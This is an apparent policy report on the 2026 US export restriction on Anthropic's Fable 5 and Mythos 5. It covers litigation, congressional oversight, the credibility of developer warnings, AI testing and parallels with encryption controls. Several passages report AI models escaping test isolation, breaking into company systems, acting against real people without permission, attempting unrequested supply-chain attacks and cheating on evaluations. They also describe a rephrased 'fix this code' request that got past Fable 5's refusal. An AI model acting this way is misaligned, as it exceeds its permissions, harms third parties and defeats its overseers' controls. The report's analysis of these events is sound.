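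The objection does not help everyone the letter affected. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that model weights are the clearest example of controlled technology, so the government had a much better case for restricting Anthropic's foreign employees who worked with them. He warns that restricting these employees could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

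Rozenshtein also gives the best argument for restricting ordinary users, which is based on the answers they receive. Someone abroad who asks for a working exploit and gets one has received information that could help them use or develop a tool for cyberattacks, and the United States already controls some of those tools. If Fable 5's filters could not reliably block such answers, BIS could argue that it had to stop all foreign access to prevent illegal exports. This argument depends on the filters being inadequate, so a judge who accepted the legal theory would still have to decide whether to examine the evidence about them or defer to officials.

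Harvard Law Review objects that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. It also expects the government to cite distillation, in which a competitor sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Giving a foreign laboratory access looks more like transferring technology if the laboratory can use it to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic had often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek were doing this, so the government could have used the company's own warnings against it.

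The journal answers that BIS has faced a similar problem with ordinary software. The deemed export rule still does not cover object code, even though an engineer can, with enough work, reconstruct source code from it. The critics have the better case on remote use because they can cite years of BIS guidance. Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible before Bloomberg published the letter.

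### Legion LegalTech v. United States

One customer, Legion LegalTech, took these questions to court in Washington on 23 June. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said losing Fable 5 had caused "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Legion thought it could never recover the ground it lost to competitors while the model was unavailable, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

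Legion asked the court to cancel the restriction. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and the law on economic sanctions, and that the models were protected informational materials. As a customer, it presumably could not dispute the technical evidence, because it had not tested the bypass or taken part in Anthropic's talks with officials.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once foreign users had access again. Spencer Fane, Legion's law firm, reports this outcome in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Diana Shutzer, who represented Legion, said the case had been about whether an agency could act "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The court never ruled on that question or on whether using a model is an export.

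The restriction lasted 18 days. A judge took six months to dismiss Karn's case, and Bernstein waited four years for his appeals ruling. A judge could have issued an emergency injunction much faster, but would have had to decide within days whether to override a national security finding.

Anthropic was in the best position to challenge the evidence, but it negotiated with the government instead. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, suggests that other companies in this position consider doing the same, since they may get a better result sooner. If they follow this advice, judges will rarely hear from the people who know the most about the software.

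Judges differed over the claim of danger behind the Pentagon's separate decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge wrote that the "empty invocation of national security" did not entitle officials to punish critics (Dent 2026, *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'*). A month later a divided appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). The two courts considered designations under different laws, and neither case was about export controls. But Legion had sued in Washington,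 where trial judges must follow that appeals court, so a future challenger might do better elsewhere.

### What Congress asked

The four House members asked 12 sets of questions in their 18 June letter to Lutnick, from the Office of Rep. Liccardo. They asked for the technical evaluations and the factual basis for the military-intelligence finding, and whether Anthropic had seen it and had a chance to fix the problem. They also asked who would decide when to restore access and by what criteria, whether other developers would get similar letters, and whether the department would make a general rule.

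They asked for a response by 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the restriction on Mythos 5, but no reply has become public. They could not force him to answer. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but usually only if the majority party supports it.

At the budget hearing in July, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies, and he wanted public rules that applied equally. Pramila Jayapal, another Democrat, worried about ad hoc enforcement. S&P Global reports that Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies instead of giving it more money for enforcement. The committee had some leverage because BIS wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Kessler said he did not think that more regulation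 "equates to more national security".

The 2018 Act also requires the Commerce Secretary to report to eight congressional committees, including the two intelligence committees, at least every 180 days on actions under section 4817. Because Lutnick cited that section, the June restriction should appear in one of these reports. But the Act does not require the Secretary to include the underlying evidence or publish the report. The president must also explain proposed changes to the export regulations to two committees in advance, but this duty does not apply to an is-informed letter because it does not change the regulations.

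### The November rule and three bills

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access, but it covers computing hardware rather than AI models. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it.

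Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule's main provision requires a licence to export advanced chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The provision controls chip shipments, so BIS did not have to decide whether remote use is itself an export. The control list no longer has an entry for model weights, so the government would probably have to send another letter or write a new entry to restrict another model. Mayer Brown suggests using the temporary category that BIS used for satellite-image software in 2020, which would at least give developers a public definition of what the government considers dangerous.

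Several members of Congress want the government to gather evidence about frontier models more systematically. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for something similar days before he received Lutnick's letter. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying the government should be able to block a model if "third-party assessment" found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

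Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | How it would handle evidence | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Proposed, not law |
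| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Proposed, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The MONITOR Act would change the timing most, because the government would have to judge a model before the public could use it, rather than three days afterwards as with Fable 5. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials and a developer could still disagree about whether the same test result was acceptable, as they did over Amazon's report. The SAFE AI Act would let the government examine a model most closely, so officials would depend less on what the developer chose to disclose, but most of the Act's measures would not start for 18 months.

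All three regulators would belong to the department that sent the June letter. They could give officials better evidence, but an outsider could challenge a decision only if the law also let a court or another independent body see that evidence. None of the proposals is likely to become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

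## What makes a developer's warning credible to a government?

When a developer with money at stake warns that its AI model is dangerous, officials have to ask how likely the developer would have been to give the same warning about a harmless model.

### Why a company might raise the alarm

The best-known accusation that a developer was raising alarm out of self-interest came from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting regulators to serve a company's interests instead of the public's. Strict rules might protect a large AI company from competition because it can pay for lawyers and testers and wait through slow approvals that would ruin a start-up. A warning can also work as an advertisement, as Apple showed with its Power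 Mac G4 commercial.

The big developers do ask for rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to set security requirements for developers, the services that host models and the businesses that use them. It also calls on governments to provide advanced AI to people who defend computer systems, which would bring OpenAI more customers.

Days before the June restriction, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a government power to block unsafe models. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) say this reversed the company's long-standing position, and they liken the tests he wanted to those for new medicines. A developer that asks for such a power runs some risk of being its first target. Sacks could still be right, because Anthropic may have expected to pass the tests more easily than smaller companies.

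By September both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), they were trying to convince investors that their businesses were sound and growing fast, and to assure governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. The most convenient message for both audiences is that the model is extremely powerful and the company has it under control, so officials have particular reason to check the claim about control.

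The usual reply to Sacks is that withholding a product costs money. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public, and customers who went to OpenAI in those weeks may not have come back. But how much Anthropic gave up is unclear. Its partners had to pay once they had used their free allowance, and if White House officials were right that the company was short of computing power, it could not have served many more customers.

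Embarrassing admissions are more believable than flattering ones. OpenAI disclosed that during internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards, its models got past the controls isolating them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Few companies would choose to advertise themselves this way. But Hugging Face could have revealed the break-in if OpenAI had not, and OpenAI used the incident to argue for stronger industry standards.

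### An example with invented numbers

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a warning should change an official's mind. All the numbers in this example are invented.

In a hypothetical group of 4,000 new models, 400 (10%) can do something dangerous. Developers issue warnings about 90% of the dangerous models and 30% of the harmless ones. That makes 360 true warnings and 1,080 false ones, so an official who hears a warning should put the chance that it is true at 25%.

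An independent laboratory then tests every model that came with a warning. Dangerous models succeed at the test 80% of the time, while harmless ones succeed 5% of the time through luck or a fault in the test. The models that succeed include 288 dangerous ones and 54 harmless ones, so the probability that one of them is dangerous rises to about 84%.

Now suppose that half of developers with a dangerous model both issue a warning and withhold the model from sale, but only 5% of those with a harmless model do, because they would lose sales and gain only publicity. Before any testing, an official who sees both steps should put the chance that the model is dangerous at 53%.

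| What the official has seen | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 3,600 | 10% |
| A warning | 360 | 1,080 | 25% |
| A warning and a successful test | 288 | 54 | 84% |
| A warning and withheld sales | 200 | 180 | 53% |
| A warning, withheld sales and a successful test | 160 | 9 | 95% |

The calculation is shorter in odds. The official starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the model is dangerous. The warning is three times as common for dangerous models as for harmless ones, so it raises the odds to 3 to 9. The test result is 16 times as common for dangerous models, which raises the odds to 48 to 9, or a probability of 84%.

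The strength of a warning depends on how often developers give it for harmless models, and its tone hardly matters. If they gave it for 90% of harmless models too, the official's estimate would stay at 10%. The routine "High" ratings that followed the warnings of 2025 risk being similarly uninformative, at least to an official who wants to pick out one model.

In the example, withholding sales is persuasive only because it is expensive. If computing shortages or a preference for exclusivity led developers to withhold 20% of harmless models instead of 5%, the 53% probability would fall to about 22%, slightly lower than after a warning alone.

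If a test doesn't find the dangerous capability that a developer warned about, the probability that the model has it drops from 25% to under 7%. But multiplying the odds this way assumes that errors in the test and the warning have different causes. If officials repeat the developer's experiment, a flaw in its design will mislead both the officials and the developer.

In practice, nobody knows these percentages. Developers have issued too few serious warnings for anyone to measure how many were false, and officials start with different estimates of how many models are dangerous. An official who first thought that 1% were dangerous would put the probability for this model at 33% after the same warning and test. Two officials could therefore read the same report, reason correctly and still disagree about whether to act.

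### Who can check a warning

CAISI and UK AISI test models for their governments, by agreement with the developers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI concentrates on risks involving hacking, biology and chemical weapons.

Test results can understate or overstate a model's abilities. UK AISI found that a model's measured ability depends on how much computing it may use during a test, so a test with a low limit can make a dangerous model look safe. It also found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which can make them look more capable than they are.

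Testing can be dangerous too. During a routine hacking test, AI agents at the institute took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The institute later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it relies on. A government that wants its own evidence about such models needs a secure place to test them.

The institute has also tested whether foreign models are catching up, which bears on availability claims. It found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In a joint test with CAISI, another Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American ones. Officials can use these results to check a developer's claims about what competitors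 can do.

Laboratory tests leave out much of what happens in a real organisation. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes an attempt to fill this gap by testing frontier models in the government's own cyber defence.

Private testing firms add staff and specialised skills. But they need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and a firm that wants to be invited back may be reluctant to publish harsh results.

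Rivals have the skill and, often, a motive to find fault. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned with safety goals than its own models, but found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to simulated abuse. The praise for o3 is more convincing than the criticism of the other two, since Anthropic had nothing to gain from it. Each company also knew the other was testing its models, which discourages unfair criticism but may also discourage fair criticism. Amazon's report on Fable 5 was not part of a mutual arrangement like this.

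### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, President Trump signed an order that invited developers to let the government examine new models before release. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that the government could get up to 30 days' access before a wider release. According to Chatham House, the period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it.

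The NSA runs the order's classified benchmarks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Developers and officials can also choose "trusted partners" to receive a model early. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) note that the order directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement" (quoted in UPI's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence*, 2026). But the June restriction and Kessler's reminder to Congress that BIS had other tools gave developers reason to doubt that they could safely decline to take part.

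This threat has mixed effects on the quality of the evidence. It should bring in developers that would otherwise stay away, including some whose models are dangerous. But a developer that has seen another company lose its customers overnight may be less candid about its worst results. With secret benchmarks, developers cannot train a model to do well on questions they have never seen, but outsiders cannot check the scores or find out whether officials judged two companies by the same standard.

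Thirty days is enough for some tests if they are ready. UK AISI took four days in November to run its hardest hacking test on GPT-6.2 Astra, but it had spent five months building the test.

The clearest early sign of the new approach was OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June, at the government's request. S&P Global reported that Kessler, at his July hearing, described the order as the current framework and said he expected more rules. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed another voluntary accord, which committed the companies to internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote Trump as calling the accord "morally binding". According to its text,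 it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

The accord gave no dates, but in December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

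The auditors will assess whether a company's controls work, so they may eventually help officials judge safeguard claims. In June, officials had no agreed way to do this. But each company hires and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient. Officials will have to allow for that unless they can see the tests behind the auditor's conclusions.

### OpenAI's "Critical" ratings

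In early September 2026, OpenAI said that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework. No model had done so before. Mathrubhumi (2026) explains that a model at this level can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed the public release and at first limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. In mid-November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with the same rating.

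This was a firmer claim than the company's precautionary biological rating of 2025, and outsiders could test it. Irregular, a security testing firm, compared GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that involve real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
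| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are evidently rough. The new model is still clearly better, but it is less clear that these results amount to "Critical", since it failed most of the hard challenges and all of the elite ones.

The British test came closer to OpenAI's definition. UK AISI and the security firm SpecterOps built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier simulations, including the one Mythos Preview completed in April, had a weak path for models to find. Zero Energy's builders left no such path and followed many of the practices security experts recommend.

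Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Luck is unlikely to explain the success of all twelve runs, since a model that could break in only three times out of four would do that about 3% of the time. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

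UK AISI said the results supported the "Critical" rating. They leave some questions about it open, because the network had no active defenders, a configuration error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended, and Zero Energy is only one network. AISI also switched off the models' hacking safeguards, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results therefore do not reflect how the models perform in public use. British officials had good evidence for OpenAI's capability claim, but this test could not show whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

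In simulations run for another British test, GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. The "Critical" rating does not cover this danger, because it rates the model's hacking ability and not whether the model might use that ability on its own initiative.

Britain responded through its National Cyber Security Centre, which advised organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. Britain had little to license, as with the American models of 2025.

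The United States could have restricted GPT-6.2 Astra as it had Fable 5, but the model was on public sale, with its safeguards on, when the British results came out. BIS may still have set conditions that were not announced, since is-informed letters are private. OpenAI had also reserved the model's strongest abilities for users it trusted, an arrangement similar to the one Commerce officials accepted for Mythos 5 in June.

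### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They did not name the algorithms or explain their methods.

Anthropic had been much more open about an earlier discovery. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details did little harm. Outsiders can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running it and seeing whether it recovers the secret key. The December weaknesses were in algorithms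 people were using, so the same openness could have helped attackers.

Outsiders therefore had to rely on people who had seen the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the NSA had briefed Britain's NCSC, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery "new" and "valid" but said it posed no immediate threat. He did not say whether British mathematicians had checked the work themselves or accepted the NSA's assessment. If they accepted it, the two agencies' agreement is weaker evidence than two separate checks would be.

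The companies' agreement is also useful evidence, because they are competitors and each would probably have been glad to expose a false claim by the other. They also took an expensive step that fits what they told the government: they sped up their own move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers. Both had planned to make the move over several years, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

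US officials responded by speeding up the replacement of the old algorithms. On 2 December the NSA called for an immediate acceleration, citing private disclosures from AI companies, and eight technology companies supported the call. That day, the NSA and two other government bodies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the government and the two companies issuing coordinated statements three days later to calm the public. None of these announcements included an export restriction.

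This response suited the problem. The models were unreleased, so there were no foreign customers to cut off, and a licence requirement would not have fixed the weaknesses in the mathematics. The companies said these weaknesses had always existed, which means somebody else could find them without using an American model.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that the companies also used the announcement to push back against proposals to restrict American AI companies' research on cryptography. "American labs are not the only research labs," they wrote. This availability claim served their interests. It is plausible, but Whitehouse confirmed only the discovery, and neither company offered evidence that a foreign laboratory was close to making the same one.

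CyberScoop notes that neither the companies nor the US government said whether the weaknesses undermined some mathematical assumptions or broke the algorithms completely. Without that information, people online speculated that banks and much of the internet might be exposed within days, and the price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Officials had apparently seen enough to believe the companies, but the public couldn't tell how serious the weaknesses were.

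## How far can encryption controls be compared with controls on frontier AI?

Opponents of the June 2026 restriction soon compared it with the encryption controls of the 1990s. Corgea, a security company, wrote, "We already ran this experiment," and recalled activists who had printed encryption code on T-shirts, which technically made the shirts weapons. Katie Moussouris proposed a new shirt in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, on the website of her company, Luta Security. It would say "fix this code" and "this shirt is a munition". The first phrase is the request at the centre of Amazon's report.

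LMG Security's *Washington Calls AI a Weapon* (2026) draws the usual lesson that a ban moves a capability elsewhere without eliminating it. *Controlling AI Export*, a column first published in the Indian newspaper *Mint*, compares the story of Phil Zimmermann and PGP with export limits on open-source AI. The columnist fears these limits could harm India's AI strategy. Three of these four pieces come from security companies, which want good tools for their own work.

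William Reinsch is a less predictable critic, since he urged the Senate in 1996 to keep the encryption controls. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the think tank CSIS, he lists encryption with night-vision equipment, satellites and fast computers as cases where strict American controls encouraged buyers to go elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives. But he thinks loose controls also fail, because the products end up in China and Russia, and that such leaks matter more now that the United States has a capable rival.

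The Economist argued in *Donald Trump’s blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026) that AI differs from encryption. It called encryption potent but "narrow in its application", and AI far more versatile. It also thought the United States had a clear lead in AI, and that this lead could become unassailable if models learned to write better versions of themselves.

A more versatile model may do more harm, but banning it also blocks more legitimate uses. The restriction on Fable 5 was meant to stop hackers, but it also cut off a company that made drafting software for lawyers.

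The Economist suggested nuclear technology as a better analogy. In 1946 Congress ended nuclear co-operation with every foreign country, including Britain, which had shared its early research during the war. Britain then built its own bomb, and co-operation resumed. This precedent is awkward for supporters of control, although Britain took years to build a bomb and most countries never built one. Graylin and Rosenwasser reject the analogy because locking up a commercial AI model like enriched uranium would affect the hundreds of millions of people who use it.

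Even The Economist did not conclude that controlling access to AI models would work. It quoted a former FBI official who said that hackers can get access by buying American identities on the black market.

### Seven differences

The table compares 1990s encryption with frontier models that run on their developers' servers, such as Fable 5. The last two columns show how each difference affects export control and how much officials need to rely on the developer's claims.

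| Difference | Encryption in the 1990s | Hosted frontier models in 2026 | Control is | Developer's word matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who called it dangerous | The NSA and the FBI | The developer, then officials | Easier | More |
| Measure of danger | Key length | No agreed measure | Harder | More |
| What customers get | A copy of the program | Answers from a server | Easier | More |
| Defence and attack | Mostly protects its user | One request can serve either | Harder | Less |
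| Cost of an equivalent | A few programmers | Vast computing power | Easier | Less |
| Changes after release | Users must install them | The developer makes them centrally | Easier | More |
| Time until replacement | Decades for DES | Months | Harder | More |

The encryption companies had never called their products dangerous, so they could attack the controls without contradicting themselves, whereas Anthropic had spent two months warning about Mythos. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog study of the restriction's effects, recounts a popular joke on the forum Hacker News about a "Doomsday Device Company" that advertises its device as the best available while arguing that such devices need regulation. A company that has given such warnings will struggle to oppose a control on principle. Officials also need its warnings more, because it may discover what its model can do before any agency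 has seen it.

In the 1990s officials could check a 40-bit limit by running test data through a product, and any laboratory would have found the same key length. Hacking ability has no equivalent number, so estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary. In June The Economist put the gap at about a year. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in overall ability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, while UK AISI put the same model four to seven months behind in hacking. These estimates measure different things, so they may all be right.

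Hacking ability is also harder to divide into good and bad uses. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked it to review the code for security problems. Fable 5 refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", and in several manual steps turned its output into scripts that test whether a repair works. A script that tests for a flaw can also help an attacker who finds a machine without the repair.

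Moussouris predicted that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic's fix partly supported her prediction, because it blocked the technique but also interrupted more harmless programming. After Fable 5 returned, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails". Officials need the developer less when judging whether a request is routine, because independent security experts can also judge this, provided someone shows them the evidence.

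Equivalent encryption software used to be cheap to make. When Walker's company could not export its e-mail program to Britain, its London office hired scientists to write another. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and CEPA, a think-tank, argues that Huawei can make only a fraction of what American manufacturers can. The American advantage may be less secure than this implies. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that Z.ai, a Beijing company, purportedly trained its GLM-5.2 model entirely on Huawei chips. A developer can also save effort by training its model on the answers of a stronger one. But since only a few organisations can build such models, governments can test the leading rivals themselves and need not rely on a developer's claims about them.

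Developers can repair a hosted model for all its users at once. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's filter in under three weeks, and no customer had to install anything. Export-grade ciphers, by contrast, stayed on web servers until 2015 because thousands of operators each had to remove them. But officials who accept a repair to a hosted model have to trust the developer to maintain it, and Reinsch warns that no fix is permanent.

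Models also go out of date much faster than ciphers. DES was 21 years old when the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine broke it. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and by 12 July the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had described OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as "clearly a Fable/Mythos class model". Z.ai announced a successor to GLM-5.2 after two months, and made it by further training the same base model, according to SemiAnalysis. A control that names one model may therefore be obsolete before officials have finished testing the next, and only the developer knows which models are coming.

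### A copy or a connection

Of the seven differences, the one between a copy and a service matters most in practice, whatever courts decide about its legal meaning. Once somebody had posted PGP to an internet discussion group, no government could get the copies back. Anthropic provided both of its models as a service, and it cut off every user within hours of receiving its letter.

Reddie nonetheless suspects that access to a hosted model may be harder to regulate than software. He is right if the aim is to admit some users and not others. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, and some people in China were using Claude despite the company's ban. A developer can easily turn a model off for everyone, but to turn it off only for foreign spies, it has to know who its customers are, and officials can hardly check that without the developer's records.

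A hosted model also stays under control only while its weights stay secret. If someone stole them, the government would be in the same position as it was with PGP, except that the thief would need expensive computers to run the model.

### What the two disputes have in common

Despite these differences, American companies complained in 2026, as they had about encryption, that controls would hurt them more than their enemies. This time the potential damage went further. Encryption controls cost companies foreign sales, but their foreign employees could usually keep working. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American AI laboratories were born abroad. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, told The Economist that barring foreign nationals from a company's models was essentially the same as stopping its research. Officials seem to have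 recognised the problem, since Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5.

In both cases, defenders also needed the restricted technology. In the 1990s banks wanted strong encryption to keep thieves out, and in 2026 security teams wanted Fable 5 to find flaws before attackers did. Officials eventually accommodated both groups, giving banks early relief from the encryption controls and restoring Mythos 5 first to a list of approved American organisations.

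In both disputes the government kept its best evidence secret. Officials blacked out the NSA's analysis of foreign encryption products, and thirty years later the Commerce Department published no evaluation of Fable 5. The Economist reported in June that the administration had told CAISI to stop making its reports public, perhaps temporarily. By late July CAISI was publishing again, releasing a joint assessment with UK AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The administration was therefore willing to publish some evaluations, but it published a finding that a Chinese model lagged behind more readily than its basis for restricting an American one.

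Secrecy makes it hard to rule out other motives. Senator Mark Warner has more access to secret information than most people, as vice-chair of the intelligence committee, and he still had doubts. CyberScoop quotes him as saying that the administration's hostility to Anthropic and its readiness to weaken other export controls raised serious questions about whether its concern was really national security.

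### Did customers switch to foreign models?

The restriction helped foreign developers promote their own models. Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to its coding subscribers on 13 June, the day after Lutnick's letter, and published the weights on 16 June under a licence that lets almost anyone use them, as Willison (2026) recorded in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. Z.ai promised "technical access without borders". The city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, based on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". *Quantitative Analysis* describes Sakana's product as a small model that coordinates others. If so, whether export controls affect it depends on whose models it coordinates.

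Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three announcements as responses to the American restriction. Only the timing and marketing can have been responses, because nobody can train a model of this size that quickly. GLM-5.2 is good evidence that foreign supply was growing anyway.

To find out whether customers moved, *Quantitative Analysis* used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to models from many developers. It gives these shares of the tokens in those requests:

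| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic | Z.ai | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June, before Fable 5 | 19.1% | 0% | 24 trillion |
| 9–15 June, launch and restriction | 20.7% | 0% | 29 trillion |
| 16–22 June, GLM-5.2 published | 17.7% | 4.7% | 32 trillion |
| 23–29 June | 17.6% | 6.7% | 32 trillion |

The study's conclusion that Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points, mainly to Z.ai, probably overstates the effect. The comparison starts from Fable 5's launch week, when curiosity would have raised Anthropic's share. Measured from the week before the launch, the loss is only 1.5 points. The table also seems to leave out Z.ai's older model, GLM-5.1, which was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day, nearly 2% of the total, so Z.ai's starting share was not really zero.

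The daily figures suggest that customers came more because of GLM-5.2 than because they had lost Fable 5. Customers who lost Fable 5 on Friday 12 June and wanted a Chinese substitute could have used GLM-5.1 at once, but its traffic fell that weekend and was still only 50 billion tokens on Monday. It jumped to 231 billion on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced that it was publishing GLM-5.2. The restriction could still have contributed, because some of these customers may have been looking for a replacement for Fable 5 and found GLM-5.1 too weak.

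Open-weight models were already spreading fast. Tunguz, an investor, calculated in early June that they handled 69% of the OpenRouter tokens he could classify. On a similar service run by the software company Vercel, their share rose from 11% in April to 29% in June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). That share was 28% on 24 June, midway through the restriction, and 62% on 22 August, more than seven weeks after it ended, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. The biggest rise therefore came when Fable 5 was available.

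Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's service changed less than its share of tokens. It received 65% of spending in May, 61% in June and 65% in July. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Fable 5's daily use returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but that nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. The first customers may have left for good, or it may just be that few teams had tried the model in the four days it was on sale in June.

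Customers of these services can change models by editing one line of code, so if the restriction had driven many of them away, the services' data should show it. Based on that data, Anthropic's loss appears to have been modest and mostly temporary. The data cannot show whether governments and large companies will avoid American models in future, because those customers take much longer to decide.

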